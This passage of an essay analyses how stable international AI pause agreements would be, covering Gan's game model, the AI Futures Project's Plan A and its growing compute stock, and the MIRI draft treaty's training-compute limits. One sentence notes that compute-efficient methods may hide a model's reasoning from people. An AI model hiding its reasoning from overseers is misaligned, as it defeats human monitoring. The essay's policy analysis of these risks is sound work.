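Nearly all of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the leader's fixed 12-month response time for illustration. He also assumes that overtaking a paused leader brings a decisive advantage. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first, so the cheating would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

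The game also uses lower risks than the rest of the model. At the scenario's 75% risk at full speed, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research makes the threat credible after six months, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 25% risk, cooperation ends almost immediately because it is worth less. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

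The finding that response time shrinks is more robust. Response time shrinks because compute grows, and it would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Limits on chip production could therefore make an agreement more stable and reduce the overhang it leaves.

### Plan A and the compute it accumulates

The AI Futures Project published an international proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its chips, and inspectors audit the data centres where training takes place. Frontier companies must also publish their algorithms under "Total Research Transparency", which *A short summary of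 AI 2040 Plan A* calls the linchpin of the plan.

Plan A relies on more hardware to improve AI while it holds back software. It would therefore build up "dry tinder", Lifland and colleagues' term for compute and other resources that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the restriction collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root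 of compute gives smaller factors of 10 and 100.

Algorithms would accumulate too, because companies could publish new methods that the agreement forbids them to use. A country that left the agreement could adopt those methods immediately. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to attempt a rapid takeoff on their own.

The AI Futures Project proposes making the accumulated compute destructible, so that the overhang would disappear if an agreement between rivals failed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that rivals would control shutdown switches in each other's chips. The United States would also build new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

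Forethought doubts that governments would destroy data centres in response to a breach of the agreement. If the United States broke it, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, or the country that cheated could soon rebuild. Presidents and public opinion change, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

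China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country keeps some older chips in storage outside the scheme, in the same ratio as before the agreement. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if everything outside storage were destroyed, it would have a tenth as much.

How much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. If an uncontrolled takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one would hardly be worse. But if compute shortages would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk was 10%, the accumulated chips could cause the disaster the plan is meant to avoid.

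Forethought therefore leans towards stopping hardware growth and improving software slowly, though it is unsure whether this is the safer option. Governments could add chips later if software proved too dangerous, but would find it very hard to destroy existing chips. However, getting the same ability from fewer chips may require methods that hide a model's reasoning, whereas larger models can reason in words people can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

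Plan A would reduce the problem somewhat by slowing hardware growth after 2033. According to Forethought, compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 in the project's own figures, compared with 0.6 in Gan's example. If we rerun Gan's equations with 0.2 OOM, the follower's catch-up time falls to the critical level after about 65 months, slightly longer than the planned five-year pause. With 0.3 OOM, it takes about 42 months. These estimates ignore China's rising share of the world's compute, which would shorten them. Plan A would also pause at a higher level of capability than Gan's example does.

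### The MIRI draft treaty and the falling cost of evasion

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, proposes a stricter agreement that could last for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of what Grok 4 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Companies could continue to run existing models, including many trained above the limit, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

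The draft also controls where chips are kept. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Factories could keep making chips, which inspectors would track.

Algorithmic progress would weaken this limit, as it does any fixed threshold. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s for 90 days. The hardware would cost around $10 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after three years 12 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. That is below the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, and the hardware would cost about $110,000 if chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate.

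Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well. They worry about steady progress, a sudden advance as large as the transformer, and new kinds of AI that need far fewer chips. The compute limit alone would do little to prevent such discoveries, since every innovation in the catalogue discussed earlier requires no more compute than the limit allows.

Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and allowing only approved methods in the larger permitted runs. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. If research continued in secret, the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds at once, though either the United States or China could block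 the change after 30 days.

Plan A is meant to deal with secret projects by letting open ones stay ahead. Around 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and according to the interview summary, a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the rest of the world. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asks whether such a project might discover a brain-like design that needs much less compute. The reply is that such breakthroughs have been rare and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them.

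This answer works less well for a treaty that stops progress, because a slow secret project can eventually pass a frontier that stands still. Destroying most of the world's chips would have a similar drawback, because a hidden stock of chips that matters little today would be very powerful if nobody else had any.

Another objection to the MIRI draft is that it keeps the chips, so a country that openly broke the treaty could resume large training runs too quickly. The largest known data centre could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them would give other countries a decade or more to respond. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and a firm willingness to enforce the treaty to prevent a breach. Concentrating chips in known places also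 makes them easier to watch and, in a crisis, to destroy.

The agreement would also need members beyond the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Could early limits fail at the worst moment?

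Strict limits burden most people immediately, while the danger they prevent may seem remote, so public support could run out just as AI approaches takeoff. If the limit was a fixed cap, developers would then have a stockpile of unused chips built up over years and a government that had just stopped restraining them. A weaker rule, or no rule until later, might have left a smaller stockpile and more public support for restrictions.

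Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous model, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control not only training but also how people run the model, especially if it could do AI research.

Lifland and colleagues add that a government that plans to act later may never do so. It could change its mind, or its officials could spend so long deciding whether AI had reached the agreed milestone that companies passed more dangerous ones. Early rules also set a precedent and give auditors practice. However, their modelling suggests that starting early mainly delays the Automated Coder and lengthens the takeoff after it by less than a later start would. Some of them consider strict limits today clearly good and others consider them neutral or only weakly good, but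 all of them support starting with moderate limits.

The objection is strongest against a fixed cap that lets the chip stock grow. It is much weaker against limits on chip production, which leave few unused chips to release, or against a small minimum share of compute for safety research, which companies have less reason to fight. It also gets stronger the further away takeoff is. The AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, so a fixed cap imposed now might have to stay in place for four years before it mattered most, while the overhang kept growing.
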